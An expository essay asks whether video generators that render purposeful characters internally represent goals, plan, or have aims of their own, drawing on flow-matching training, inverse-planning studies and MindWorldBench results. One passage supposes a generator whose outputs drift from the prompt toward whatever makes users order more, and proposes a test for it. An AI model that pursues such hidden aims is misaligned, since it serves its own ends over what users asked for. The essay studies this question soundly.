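# Depicted agents and the video generator: does modelling purposeful behaviour produce goal-directed computation?

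## The character, the generator and four meanings of "goal-directed"

A video generator is a program that turns a written description, a still picture or both into a short video. Its core is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose settings come from training on millions of recorded clips. The people and animals in the output often behave as if they had purposes. They reach for cups, run from danger and look for the way out of a room. Whether anything inside the program corresponds to those purposes is unsettled, partly because people mean several different things by "goal-directed".

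Suppose a user asks a video generator for "a dog fetches a ball in a park", and the resulting clip shows a terrier chasing a ball, picking it up and trotting back. Does anything here want the ball? No real dog was filmed, and the user wants only the clip. Viewers see a dog that wants the ball, but they may be supplying the wanting themselves. That leaves the network, for which there are two separate possibilities: it might contain an internal state that represents what the dog is after, or it might have aims of its own.

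The terrier is a depicted agent, meaning a person, animal or figure in the output that appears to pursue a goal. The generator is the trained network and the sampling procedure that draws clips from it. People can easily attribute the properties of one to the other.

### The rule and the things it produces

People who study language models met the same puzzle earlier. GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2020, could continue a story about a smuggler so that he schemed, bribed and improvised. It would just as readily write the customs officer who catches him. In 2022, writers on AI alignment, the study of how to keep AI systems acting as their builders and users intend, proposed terms for this. They called the model, run repeatedly on its own output, a simulator, and the characters and things in that output simulacra.

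They compared the predictor to the laws of physics, which govern both a student in an exam and the desk she sits at. If she fails, we attribute the failure to her and not to the laws. The laws determine how a scene changes from one moment to the next, whether it contains agents, rocks or weather. An agent in the scene can have goals even though the rule that updates the scene has none. It follows that one predictor can produce characters with opposite aims. A better predictor also does not have to produce more capable characters, because predicting a foolish character accurately means reproducing the character's foolishness.

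Critics object that the word "simulator" implies too much. A simulation ordinarily works out the state of a system and steps it forward in time, and a text predictor may do neither. Their example is a document that gives a cryptographic hash (a string that is easy to compute from a phrase but practically impossible to turn back into it) and then the phrase itself. Whoever wrote the document had the phrase first, so a program that reproduced the writer's procedure would pick a phrase, hash it and print the hash before the phrase. A network trained to predict the next piece of text tends instead to produce a random-looking string followed by an unrelated phrase, because training scores each small prediction and barely rewards choosing and hashing a phrase first.

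Defenders of the vocabulary reply that they never claimed the network contains a model of the author. They take the simulation to be the sampling loop, in which the text so far is the state and the network supplies the rule that extends it. That reply seems right, but a claim about the loop doesn't describe what the network computes to produce its output. The distinction between the rule and its product still holds, and any claim about goals inside the rule needs separate evidence.

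The distinction carries over easily to video. The generator that renders the terrier will also render a second terrier competing for the ball, a dog asleep beside it, and the rain. But while written text is full of direct statements about motive for a text predictor to train on, such as "she went back for her keys", a camera records bodies from outside. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video models, defines a video as a partial and lossy trace of an underlying world, so different states of that world can give indistinguishable footage. The definition is mainly meant for physical states, but it fits motives even better. A dog that wants the ball and a dog that wants the biscuit it gets for bringing the ball back may run identically for five seconds.

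Some information about a character's goals comes from words. Captions accompany many training clips, the user's prompt may name a motive, and a character in a clip with sound can say what it wants. A still image offers less information than a silent clip because it doesn't show speed, changes of direction or the order of events, so viewers have to rely on posture and gaze. A picture of a dog crouched over a ball could show a dog about to play or one refusing to give the ball up.

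### How readily people see purpose in motion

Viewers fill this gap easily. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. The figures were cardboard cut-outs on a glass plate, which the experimenters moved a short distance between exposures. They showed the film twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked only for an account of what happened. All but one described living beings, mostly people but in two cases birds, and nineteen told a connected story. The remaining woman kept almost entirely to geometrical terms, but she too called the large triangle "he" by the end.

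Another 36 viewers were told to treat the shapes as persons and answer questions about them. Of these, 35 described the large triangle as aggressive, quarrelsome, domineering or something similar. Because these viewers had been told to see persons, the free descriptions are better evidence that people see agents unprompted.

Heider and Simmel also tried to work out which features of the film produced which interpretation. Much depended on timing. When one shape moves up to another and stops, and the other then starts to move in the same direction, viewers see the first shape hit the second. The experimenters showed the film backwards to 44 more women. Reversing the film changes the order of the movements, so the small triangle appears to hit the large one instead of the other way round. But the door never moved unless a shape was touching it, and viewers saw the shape as moving the door whether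 the film ran forwards or backwards. All but two of the women who saw the reversed film still interpreted it as human action, although their stories varied far more.

The motive viewers attributed to a movement depended on its surroundings. "We cannot read off the motivation from the movements themselves," Heider and Simmel wrote, using the example of the disc going into the house. Of the 14 viewers who gave a cause for this in their free descriptions, 11 said the disc was hiding or running for shelter, two said the large triangle pushed it in, and one said it did not want to be with the large triangle. The fight outside made hiding the natural reading. In their everyday example, a dog running behind a rabbit appears to chase it, whereas a small rabbit running behind a big one appears to follow it.

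A small change in the picture can trigger the effect. Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism* describes two displays of a red and a green circle that produce nearly the same image on the retina. In one, the red circle seems to want to catch the green one, and the green one seems to want to get away. But *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* reports that many researchers still use the original black-and-white film, so the finer details of what viewers reported in 1944 may be partly specific to that film.

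A viewer's impression of a generated video reflects the motion and its context, but doesn't reveal how the motion was produced. The cardboard had no goals, but the two people who moved it between exposures presumably had a plot in mind. Someone watching the terrier can't tell from the clip whether the generator is more like the cardboard or the animators.

### How a generator makes a clip

Raw video is bulky, so most generators begin with compression. A separate network, the encoder, turns the frames into a much smaller block of numbers, the latents, and a matching decoder turns latents back into frames. According to *Self-Refining Video Sampling* (2026), this greatly reduces computation while keeping the essential layout of the video in space and time. *Conditional Residual Prediction* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the encoder of Wan2.1, an open video model from Alibaba, which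 encodes the first frame as its own latent and each later group of four frames as one latent. At 16 frames a second, each of those later latents covers a quarter of a second of the terrier's run, and five seconds of video become about twenty latents.

The generator works on these latents, and it learns by repairing damage. In the version called flow matching, as Wu and colleagues set it out, the training program takes the latents z₀ of a real clip, draws a block of random noise ε of the same size, picks a number k between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

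zₖ = (1 − k) · z₀ + k · ε

At k = 0 this is the clean clip and at k = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture zₖ, the number k and a condition c such as a caption. It has to output the velocity, which is the difference ε − z₀, the straight line leading from the clip to the noise. The training loss is the average squared error of that output:

‖ v(zₖ, k, c) − (ε − z₀) ‖²

Training adjusts the network's settings to reduce this error over a vast number of clips, noise blocks and values of k. Diffusion models, an older and closely related family, mix clip and noise in different proportions and often train the network to predict the noise itself. Neither loss measures whether the dog gets the ball, so a recording of a dog that overruns the ball and loses interest is as good a training example as a clean retrieve.

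To make a new clip, the program starts at k = 1 with nothing but noise. The seed, a single number, fixes which noise. The network outputs a velocity, and the program takes a short step against it:

zₖ₋Δ = zₖ − Δ · v(zₖ, k, c)

Each such pass, called a denoising step, turns a noisy video into a slightly less noisy one. The program repeats it until k reaches 0 and then passes the result to the decoder. Using more steps follows the path from noise to clip more closely but takes more computation. A single step from pure noise would produce a blur, because pure noise is compatible with countless clips and a network that minimises squared error outputs an average of them. Each step also implies a guess at the finished video, called the clean-sample estimate, which researchers can inspect while the clip is still forming.

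The condition makes the clip show a dog and a ball. *Anchored Video Generation* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a language network converts the prompt into a list of vectors and, at each pass, cross-attention adds a weighted mixture of those vectors to every part of the noisy latents. A first frame enters more directly. The program encodes it and attaches its latents to the noisy ones, so the layout of the park is there from the start and the network fills in what follows. Most systems also strengthen the prompt's effect through guidance. The network computes one velocity with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference. In the notation of *PropFly* (2026), with a strength ω and ∅ for the empty prompt, the velocity used is v(∅) + ω · (v(c) − v(∅)). Any ω above 1 pushes the clip past what the prompt alone would give.

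Generators differ in how they handle time within a scene. The dominant method denoises all the frames of a clip together. *BAgger* (2025) attributes most of the best results in the field to models of this kind, which produce clips of fixed length. *ABot-World-0* (2026) notes that each frame in these models can draw on both past and future frames, which suits tasks such as filling in the middle of a scene but makes it hard to deliver frames as they are generated. The alternative is to produce short chunks in sequence, each conditional on the ones before it. This suits live and interactive video, but errors accumulate. Zheng and colleagues measured image quality over twenty chunks. Their baseline model's score stayed level when it continued real footage (0.824 in the first chunk and 0.822 in the last) but fell to 0.592 when it continued its own output. Accumulated error may therefore explain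 why a terrier forgets the ball late in a long sequential clip, and this possibility needs checking before the lapse is attributed to a change of purpose.

Some models are hybrids of the two. *BiWM* (2026) generates video chunk by chunk but lets each new chunk alter the internal record of the old ones. It distinguishes the two approaches by whether finished frames can change afterwards, regardless of how many frames the model produces at a time.

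The comparison with physics fits joint generators less well than sequential ones. A sequential generator carries a scene forward, roughly as the 2022 vocabulary describes. A joint generator denoises all five seconds of the clip together, so there is no moment at which the ball is in the air and its landing place is still undecided. The place where the ball comes to rest can influence the dog's first stride, because both are present as noisy guesses from the start. If the terrier sets off towards the right patch of grass before the ball comes down, it looks like anticipation, but consistency between the beginning and end of the clip would explain it equally well.

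### Four claims about one clip

Someone who calls the terrier clip "goal-directed" could be making any of four claims. Wu and colleagues insist on separating claims about physical worlds in a similar way: a generator may produce plausible frames, follow its prompt, keep a consistent world, or be useful for decisions, and the stronger claims need stronger evidence. Their scale does not cover wants, so claims about goals need their own distinctions.

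The weakest claim is that the clip looks purposeful. The terrier runs at the ball, slows down in time and takes it in its mouth, and viewers say it is fetching. The evidence needed is viewers' descriptions, preferably free ones like those Heider and Simmel collected, of both the intact clips and control clips in which the ball is missing or the motion runs backwards. If viewers describe fetching in the intact clips and not in the controls, the claim is supported. This would not show that the network's computation is goal-directed, since viewers also saw purpose in the moving cardboard shapes of Heider and Simmel's film.

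The generator has a goal representation if an internal state stands for what the depicted agent is after, and changing that state changes the agent's behaviour to match. For example, a video might show a dog in a park with a stick and a ball on the grass. The network may have one pattern of activity that goes with seeking the ball and another that goes with seeking the stick. Replacing the first with the second halfway through generation should make the dog head for the stick, wherever it started, while the park stays the same. Only reading the dog's target from the network's activity would be weaker evidence, since that activity might just reflect the direction the dog is heading.

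Some of the literature builds this claim into its definitions. In the survey *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence*, Yue, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a video model as an implicit world model that updates a hidden state and a renderer that turns this state into pictures. They write that the world model encodes the behaviours, interactions and goals of the agents in it, but add that in practice the state is implicit and the whole process is a single mapping from input to video. They also describe a separate "mental world model" for intentions and preferences, which may emerge in more advanced systems. The survey provides a way to describe generators, but showing that a particular network holds a particular dog's goal still requires an intervention like the swap.

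A network can represent a goal without planning. Planning means comparing possible courses of action by whether they reach the goal, and choosing one on that basis. A network could represent that a dog is after a ball and combine this with the most common way dogs approach balls in its training clips, which is in a straight line. One test would put a fence with two gaps between the dog and the ball. The nearer gap opens into a closed pen, and the farther one opens onto the lawn where the ball lies. If the dog takes the farther gap in layouts unlike those in the training clips, that is some evidence of planning. Better evidence would be internal states that correspond to both routes, with the choice between them depending on which route gets through. If the back of the pen were opened, the preference should switch. Two faint routes in an early denoising step would not be enough, since averaging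 over possible clips produces the same picture. Yue and colleagues use "planning" more loosely, for the ability to generate arbitrarily long videos of complex tasks from an initial state. A generator might do that by extending each moment in a familiar way, without comparing courses of action.

Even if the network plans the terrier's route, it need not want the ball. A novelist can plan a burglary in detail without wanting the jewels. The same generator would plan for the rival dog in the next clip, or let the terrier fail if the prompt asked for that. The remaining claim is that the generator has a goal of its own, meaning that it tends to choose outputs for their effects beyond the clip. For example, its clips might drift away from what the prompt asks for and towards whatever makes people order another. To test for this, researchers would hold the prompts fixed, vary the consequences of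 the clips, give the generator a way to detect the difference, and check whether its output changes with the consequences.

The loss described above does not directly train the generator to have a goal of its own, because training compares a predicted velocity with a known answer, and nothing that happens after a clip is finished affects the loss. This is a reason, though not proof, to expect no such goal from this stage of training. The characters in a clip are not evidence either way, since a generator with such a goal might show it even in footage of an empty beach.

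## When predicting purposeful motion requires keeping track of a goal

A video generator is trained to match recordings, many of which show people and animals pursuing goals. Whether the network must keep track of those goals to match the recordings closely depends on how much information the goals add to what the frames already show. We start with an ideal predictor, one with unlimited computing power, because we can write down its forecasts exactly.

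### Averaging over possible goals

Suppose a character has made a few moves and the predictor has to give probabilities for the next one. If g stands for a possible goal, the ideal forecast is

p(next | past) = Σ_g p(g | past) · p(next | past, g)

where "past" covers everything available so far, including the room and any caption. For each goal, the predictor multiplies the probability that the character has it by the probability of the next move if it does, and then adds up the results. If a hand's movement so far makes a cup three times as likely a target as the phone beside it, the forecast is three parts reaching for the cup and one part reaching for the phone.

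This is an ordinary rule of probability that holds for any variable g, even the colour of the character's socks, so it can't show that a good predictor has to store goals. Goals are convenient because they make the last factor easy to work out. Someone who wants the cup will probably reach for it by a short route, even across a table that nobody has filmed.

Generators trained with squared error follow a version of the same rule. The velocity that minimises the expected error is an average over goals:

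v*(zₖ, k, c) = Σ_g p(g | zₖ, c) · E[ε − z₀ | zₖ, c, g]

Here E[…] is the average velocity over the clips in which the character has goal g. The evidence about the goal comes from the noisy clip zₖ and the condition c. When that evidence is consistent with two goals, the best output is a blend of the two corresponding futures.

The remaining problem is how to get from moves to goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people do it by running a planner backwards. They begin with a forward planner, a rule that turns a goal and a layout into probable moves. In their version every step has a cost until the agent reaches its goal, and the agent usually picks the move that leads there most cheaply. A setting β controls how reliably it does so, since a low β allows more detours and mistakes. Bayes' rule then reverses the direction of inference:

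p(g | moves, layout) ∝ p(moves | g, layout) · p(g | layout)

A goal becomes more probable when the moves are a sensible way to reach it and less probable when they are a detour. Putting these updated probabilities into the mixture formula gives a forecast of the next move.

To see whether people reason like this, Baker and his colleagues showed 16 volunteers a dot moving through a maze of 17 by 9 squares with three marked targets. Each time the animation paused, the volunteers rated how likely each target was to be the dot's goal. The best version of the model, in which the agent occasionally switches goals, had a correlation of 0.97 with the average ratings. A much cruder rule, which picks whatever object the last move headed towards, reached 0.96. These figures measure agreement with human viewers, so they are weak evidence about what a neural network has to do, but they do show that the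 direction of travel often reveals the goal.

### Two doors in an open room

A small example shows how well such a crude rule can predict. A character stands in a wide room with door A on the left and door B on the right, and is equally likely to be heading for either. Each step takes the character towards the intended door with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1. We score a forecast in bits as −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. A 50–50 forecast always scores 1 bit.

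The simplest useful rule is to predict that each step will repeat the direction of the last. Two steps in a row match if both go towards the door or both go away from it, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Forecasting the same direction with 82% probability gives an average loss of about 0.68 bits a step. A predictor given the door in advance would forecast a step towards the door with 90% probability, for an average loss of about 0.47 bits. This information reduces the loss by 0.21 bits a step, which seems to favour representing goals.

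But a program with one counter and no concept of a door can capture the whole gain. Let n be the number of left steps minus the number of right steps. Each left step multiplies the odds on door A by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each right step divides them by 9, so the odds are 9ⁿ to 1. After two left steps the odds are 81 to 1, and the probability of another left is 89%. Averaged over all the walks the character might take, the prediction loss is 0.59 bits on the third step and 0.50 on the fifth, and it keeps falling towards 0.47. No method that works from the steps alone can do better, because the order of the steps carries no further information about the door.

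In this room, the counter can fairly be called a record of the goal, since we can calculate the odds on door A from it. Wanting door A and tending to go left produce the same walk here, so we couldn't tell from anything the character does in the room which description fits the predictor better.

### A dead end

Now suppose the character starts in an alcove that opens only to the left. From the opening, it can continue left to door A or turn back to the right, around the outside of the alcove, to door B. It has to step left first in either case, so after that step the two doors are still equally likely.

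The counter treats the step like any other. It puts the odds at 9 to 1 for door A and gives another left step a probability of 82%, although left and right are equally likely. Its loss is 0.29 bits if the character continues left and 2.47 bits if it turns right. The average is about 1.38 bits, compared with 1 bit for a 50–50 guess, so the counter does worse here than a predictor with no memory. The loss grows in a deeper alcove. After three forced steps, the counter puts the odds at 729 to 1 for door A, and its average loss on the next step is about 1.73 bits.

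To correct the forecast, the predictor has to weight each step by how much more probable it was under one goal than under the other in this layout. A forced step gets no weight because it was equally probable under both goals. The Bayesian calculation does this weighting automatically.

Baker and colleagues found the same weakness in the last-move rule. In some of their mazes, a gap in a wall provided a shortcut to target B. If the dot went round the wall instead, that suggested it was heading for target A. When the dot's recent moves fitted both targets equally well, viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, whereas the last-move rule gave them about equal ratings. Trials of this kind accounted for all of the rule's serious errors, but there were too few of them to lower its overall score much.

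Obstacles therefore make the layout matter, but a stored table could still predict movement without using goals. For each layout and position, it would list what characters did next, without mentioning doors. The alcove's entry would be "after leaving, left half the time and right half the time". The difficulty is the table's size. A five-by-five grid of open or blocked squares has 2²⁵ possible layouts, about 33.6 million, not counting the different positions of the doors and the character. A network could fill gaps by case-based generalization, imitating the most similar layout it has seen, but that fails when moving a single wall reverses the route. A rule that works out a route from a goal and a layout can handle a new room without a stored entry.

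The difference is clearer when the agent starts from a new place. In another experiment, Baker and his co-authors showed 23 people an agent travelling to the same target from several places, then asked which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. In some conditions, every earlier path had passed through the same out-of-the-way square, and viewers increasingly expected the agent to go there again. Predictions from a model that allowed for an intermediate goal correlated with their judgments at 0.96, compared with 0.54 for an extended last-move rule. A model with only a final goal always predicted the direct route and scored −0.03, so representing a goal doesn't help if it is the wrong kind.

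Researchers could also use the swap test from the ball-and-stick example to distinguish a goal from a directional bias when the character is in a dead end. They would switch the state from "door A" to "door B" while the character is still in the alcove. If the state represents a goal, the character should still step left before turning right. If the state is only a directional bias, the switch would send the character straight into the wall.

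### Where information about the goal comes from

A video generator can get a character's goal from three sources, the most direct of which is the prompt. "She wants her umbrella" specifies the goal almost completely. "She walks to the hall stand and picks up her umbrella" also specifies the route, so a clip that follows it correctly is little evidence of whether the network used a goal. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raises the same difficulty for physics. If a prompt mentions a falling apple and the apple falls, the model may have followed the dynamics of the scene or merely the text.

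*MindWorldBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests video generators with prompts that leave out the action. An image fixes the state of the world, and the text describes only what the character perceives, believes or wants. The generator has to work out what the character intends and what action follows, then produce a video of it. An example involving a false belief shows that keeping track of a goal is sometimes insufficient. A man who wants an object and wrongly thinks it is in a certain box should open that box, even though it's empty. A predictor that combined his goal with the true layout would wrongly send him to the object's actual location. All eleven generators tested often made errors in getting from mental states to actions.

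The first frame shows the layout, the objects a character could plausibly want, and the character's posture and gaze. A woman in a coat who is looking at an umbrella stand probably isn't about to sit down. This evidence bears mostly on p(g | layout), the probability of a goal before anyone has moved, which a network can learn from what people in similar scenes usually do.

The third source is earlier motion, which works as it did in the two-door room. It is available when a generator continues an existing clip or produces a video in sequence. A longer history would help more, since people repeat themselves. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians with lasting preferences among 24 destinations. They gave their network ten earlier trips by the same pedestrian to infer preferences, and five recent trips as evidence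 of which places the pedestrian now believed were closed. A five-second clip of a stranger has no such history, so the prompt and the first frame probably provide most of the information in ordinary use.

A generator that denoises all frames together can also use evidence from later frames. At moderate noise levels in training, those frames still show the figure standing at door B, and the network can use them to fill in the walk that leads there. It has to predict the destination only when the noise is heavy enough to hide the ending.

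### Why the loss gives goals little weight

Even when keeping track of a goal would improve the prediction, it may reduce the loss only slightly, because the loss averages over the whole video. Suppose a figure covers 2% of the frame, and its choice of door becomes visible only in the last second of a five-second clip. If the model predicts the wrong door, it gets two patches wrong for that second, one where the figure shouldn't be and one where it should. Together they make up 0.8% of the video, and the rest is grass, brickwork, cloth and light.

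In *VideoJAM*, Chefer, Singer and colleagues (2025) found that the usual loss depends little even on motion. They added a random amount of noise to each of 35,000 training videos and recorded the loss of the video model DiT-4B. Then they shuffled the frames of each video and measured the loss again. A model that relied on the order of events should do much worse on shuffled footage, but the loss barely changed at noise levels matching the first 60 of 100 generation steps. In a separate test, the team found that these steps also determine a clip's coarse motion.

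This is visible in the output, where a larger model of the same type made a jogger step repeatedly on the same leg, even though jogging is common in training footage. Chefer and colleagues take this as a sign that more data and bigger models may not be enough to fix the problem. They retrained the model to predict a map of the motion alongside the pictures, and it then reacted strongly to shuffling. However, the retrained model also received a noisy motion map as input, so it had more information than the original.

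If the loss is this insensitive to the order of frames, it is presumably even less sensitive to purposes. A character who walks smoothly to the wrong door still moves coherently, so a motion map would show no error. However, a network trained on enough clips may learn regularities that reduce the loss only slightly per clip, once it has learned the ones that reduce it a lot. The experiment with shuffled frames tested a single model from early 2025 and doesn't rule this out.

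### Several goals for the same video

Another obstacle, which better training wouldn't remove, is that the same behaviour is compatible with many goals. In its milder form, the problem comes from having seen too little, as with the dog that may want the ball or only the biscuit. Baker and colleagues point out that an infinite number of goals can explain any behaviour, because an observer can always invent a chain of intermediate goals that follows the path exactly. They deal with this by giving complicated goals a low prior probability. More footage also helps, especially if it shows behaviour from other starting points.

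A harder form of ambiguity about the goal remains however much footage is available. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) separate an agent's goal from the way it decides. They express the goal as a reward function, which assigns a value to every action in every situation, and the way of deciding as a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. They prove this with a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed behaviour.

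Suppose we have watched a character in every possible room, and it always takes the shortest route to door A. The natural explanation is that it wants to reach door A and chooses its actions well. It could also want to avoid door A and always choose the worst available action for that goal. Or it could want nothing and follow a fixed routine, or find each step rewarding in itself and never look ahead. All these explanations predict the same video, frame for frame, so no improvement in prediction can favour one over another.

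Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest account of an agent's behaviour isn't enough to identify its goals. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any account that fits the behaviour already contains enough information to generate it, and a few extra instructions turn that behaviour into the account "wants nothing and follows this routine", which is therefore about as short as an account can be. An account that reverses every preference and assumes a planner that always chooses badly is about as long as the sensible one, because it adds only two minus signs. They also conjecture that the account people would endorse is longer than these degenerate ones, since it has to describe human biases in detail. In their view, people can agree about each other's motives because they share assumptions about what reasonable behaviour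 looks like, and these can't come from observing behaviour alone.

This means that a video generator can't learn the human interpretation of a scene from pixels alone. It might learn it from captions, because the people who write them say that the dog wants the ball, never that it is trying to avoid the ball and failing.

The ambiguity matters less for the swap test. If the swap sends the character to door B by a sensible route, labelling the new state "seeks B" or "avoids B, with reversed judgment" makes no difference to what the network does. We could detect a fixed routine because the route wouldn't change. We could also distinguish a goal from the account in which every step is its own reward, because under that account changing the destination would mean rewriting the value of every step in every room, whereas a goal needs only one change.

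### Does good prediction force a goal representation?

The case that prediction requires keeping track of a goal starts with a perfect predictor. In the open two-door room, the probability of a left step is 0.1 + 0.8 · p(A), where p(A) is the probability that the character is heading for door A. Since p(A) can be calculated from this forecast, a perfect predictor must contain that information, however it works internally. In rooms with obstacles, it must also retain the information while the next step doesn't depend on the goal. If an early gesture showed that the character wanted door B, a predictor that lost this information during the forced walk out of the alcove would have to guess which way the character would turn at the junction.

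A predictor could still store the information separately for each room, but the table would grow large as rooms and goals multiply. With 100 kinds of goal and 10,000 layouts, it would have a million entries, and each new layout would add 100 more. One state for the goal, combined with a general method for finding routes, would work for all of them. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) treats this kind of reuse as the point of goal inference, since a goal learned in one setting lets an observer predict what the agent will do in a new one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) also treats goals and beliefs as the natural basis for predicting an agent in unfamiliar conditions. It proves limits on how well this can work from behavioural data alone, even assuming that a model of the world guides the agent.

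Networks can also learn to represent something that is not given explicitly in their training data. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a language model trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. The model developed a representation of the board that played a causal role in its predictions. Keeping track of the board helped it predict legal moves, and keeping track of what a character wants might similarly help a video generator predict where the character goes. The analogy is imperfect because the moves of an Othello game determine the position exactly, whereas a character's movements can fit more than one goal.

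The case against starts from how people actually behave in front of cameras. Most of the time they do the usual thing in the usual place. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, give the example of someone stepping into a crosswalk. To predict what happens next, we don't need to know where the person is going, because a "crosswalk script" is enough. Their system asks a language model to write many short programs that could have produced the moves so far, weights each program by how well it fits, and averages their forecasts. This is the mixture formula again, with programs in place of goals:

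p(next | past) = Σ_λ p(λ | past) · p(next | past, λ)

They tested it in a grid world and in a simulator of household robots. It beat the alternatives, which included a method that explicitly infers beliefs and goals, by as much as 50% in accuracy. The grid world favoured their approach somewhat, because its characters were themselves small programs. That doesn't explain the approach's success in the household simulator, where a language model controlled the robot. But some of the successful programs come close to representing a goal. A program for bringing toys to chairs looks for toys and heads for chairs wherever they are, and it's hard to say what a goal representation would add.

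Even when information about goals improves prediction, training may not favour storing the goal separately. Doering and colleagues built a network that had to pass its estimates of a pedestrian's preferences and beliefs through explicit, labelled channels before it predicted a destination. It predicted better than networks trained without those labels, but only about as well as a network that received the same labels and could bypass the channels. The advantage of the explicit channels was that the researchers could edit them. Substituting a different preference moved the predicted destination to match, and marking a place as closed made it a less likely choice, though the effect was less orderly. Ordinary training doesn't reward this editability, and Doering's team had to supply the true preferences and beliefs from the simulator, which aren't available for a recording of a real dog.

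Video generators also have less need to carry information forward than the alcove example suggests. Wang and colleagues note that large video models usually keep no compact summary of the world and use the whole history of frames as their state. The prompt is available at every denoising step too, so a network can access "door B" again at the junction and doesn't have to carry the goal through the forced steps. It would still need to turn those words into the right movement, but a learned association between the phrase, the visible door and a familiar way of walking might be enough.

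Early models that learned about agents from observation showed little understanding of goals. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) tested deep-learning models on expectations that infants have by the end of their first year, such as that an agent will go for a goal it can reach over one it can't. In each test, the model sees an agent behave in eight demonstrations and then judges whether a ninth episode is plausible (*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, 2022). The models did worse than the infants. They are far smaller and older than current generators, so their failure only shows that learning to predict agents doesn't guarantee this kind of understanding.

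The disagreement is largely about what is in the training clips. If dogs nearly always run straight at the ball, a network can predict them very well from their heading and a few scripts, and representing a goal would barely improve its predictions. Clips are more informative when a dog behind a fence has to turn away from the ball to find the gate. Training on many of these, with the gate in a different place each time, favours a network that represents the ball as the dog's goal. If such clips are rare, mistakes on them would hardly affect the loss, and a generator could score well on ordinary footage while sending the dog into the fence.

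## Whether generated characters act on what they want and believe

Researchers therefore need tests in which the right action depends on what the character wants or believes. In MindWorldBench, Li and colleagues give a character a motive and leave the generator to fill in the action. In SVBench, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the opening of a psychology experiment, such as a woman straining for a pen she can't reach while a boy looks on, and score what the generated video shows next.

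### A motive without an action

MindWorldBench has 744 prompts for 372 pictures, with pairs of prompts that share a picture and differ only in the character's mental state. A picture in this format might show a woman at a table with a glass of water and a folded blanket. In one prompt, her throat would be dry, and in the other she would feel cold, but neither would mention drinking or wrapping up. Without the pairs, a generator could do well by showing people doing whatever is usual with the objects in front of them.

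Five experts mapped out each case, from the state of the world to the person's beliefs and desires to the intended action. They kept a case only if two reviewers agreed on it. The step that turned a case into a prompt had no access to the intended action, so the wording could not reveal it. Eleven generators then made clips of five to eight seconds.

The judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google vision-language model that answers questions about images and video. It classified the character's action as one of two candidates or something else. Intention accuracy is the share of clips in which the action fits the stated mental state. World-state maintenance is the share in which the scene afterwards still agrees with the facts. The judge also rated visual quality and commonsense plausibility from 1 to 5.

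| Generator | Visual quality | Commonsense plausibility | Intention accuracy (%) | World-state maintenance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Kling V3 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 47.2 | 66.3 |
| Wan2.6 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 39.0 | 59.9 |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 4.3 | 4.3 | 29.3 | 52.9 |
| Wan2.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 28.7 | 54.0 |
| CogVideoX | 3.9 | 4.0 | 27.7 | 54.2 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 23.0 | 68.3 |
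| LongCat-Video | 4.4 | 4.6 | 22.2 | 65.1 |
| Runway Gen-4 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 18.6 | 49.4 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 13.0 | 32.5 |
| LTX2.3 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 11.9 | 58.7 |

Visual quality and fitting actions don't go together in these results. LTX2.3 produced some of the better-looking clips but had the lowest intention accuracy, while Google's Veo 3.1 had the highest intention accuracy and tied for the worst visual quality.

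If the two prompts in a pair call for different actions, a generator that ignored the mental state but always had the character perform one of the two candidate actions would be right half the time. Only Veo 3.1 scored above 50%. LTX2.3's score of 11.9% is so far below it that the characters in most of its clips probably did neither action. Li and colleagues accept that such a clip can't show whether the model inferred the right behaviour from the mental state. The woman with the dry throat may sit still because the generator hasn't learned how thirst affects behaviour, or because it tends to produce little movement.

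The paired prompts give better evidence. Veo 3.1 got both prompts right in 54.2% of pairs, Wan2.6 in 51.1% and Kling in 50.0%, compared with 8.3% for LTX2.3. A generator that showed one of the two actions at random would get both right a quarter of the time, and one that always showed the same action for a given picture would never get both right. Rates of 50% or more are hard to explain unless the description of the character's mental state changed what the character did.

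These rates don't fit the main table. If Wan2.6 gets both prompts right in 51.1% of pairs, it must get at least 51.1% of the individual prompts right, yet its intention accuracy in the table is 39.0%. LTX2.3's pair results imply that about 30% of its individual clips were right, well above the 11.9% in the table. The pair results must therefore cover a different set of clips or follow a different scoring rule. Another breakdown, which combines actions with world states, implies that at most 38.3% of Veo 3.1's clips showed the right action, against 59.5% in the table. These discrepancies don't change the finding that most generators do badly, but they make the leaders' exact scores uncertain.

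### Acting on the facts instead of the belief

Li and colleagues single out an error they call omniscient bias, in which a character acts on what is true instead of what it believes. The man from the earlier example should open an empty box, but he behaves as though he had seen the whole picture that the generator received.

Because people in ordinary footage rarely search in the wrong place, a video generator may show a character reaching for an object where it really is, even when the prompt says the character believes it is elsewhere. The first frame also shows the true layout in full detail, while only a few words in the prompt describe the false belief.

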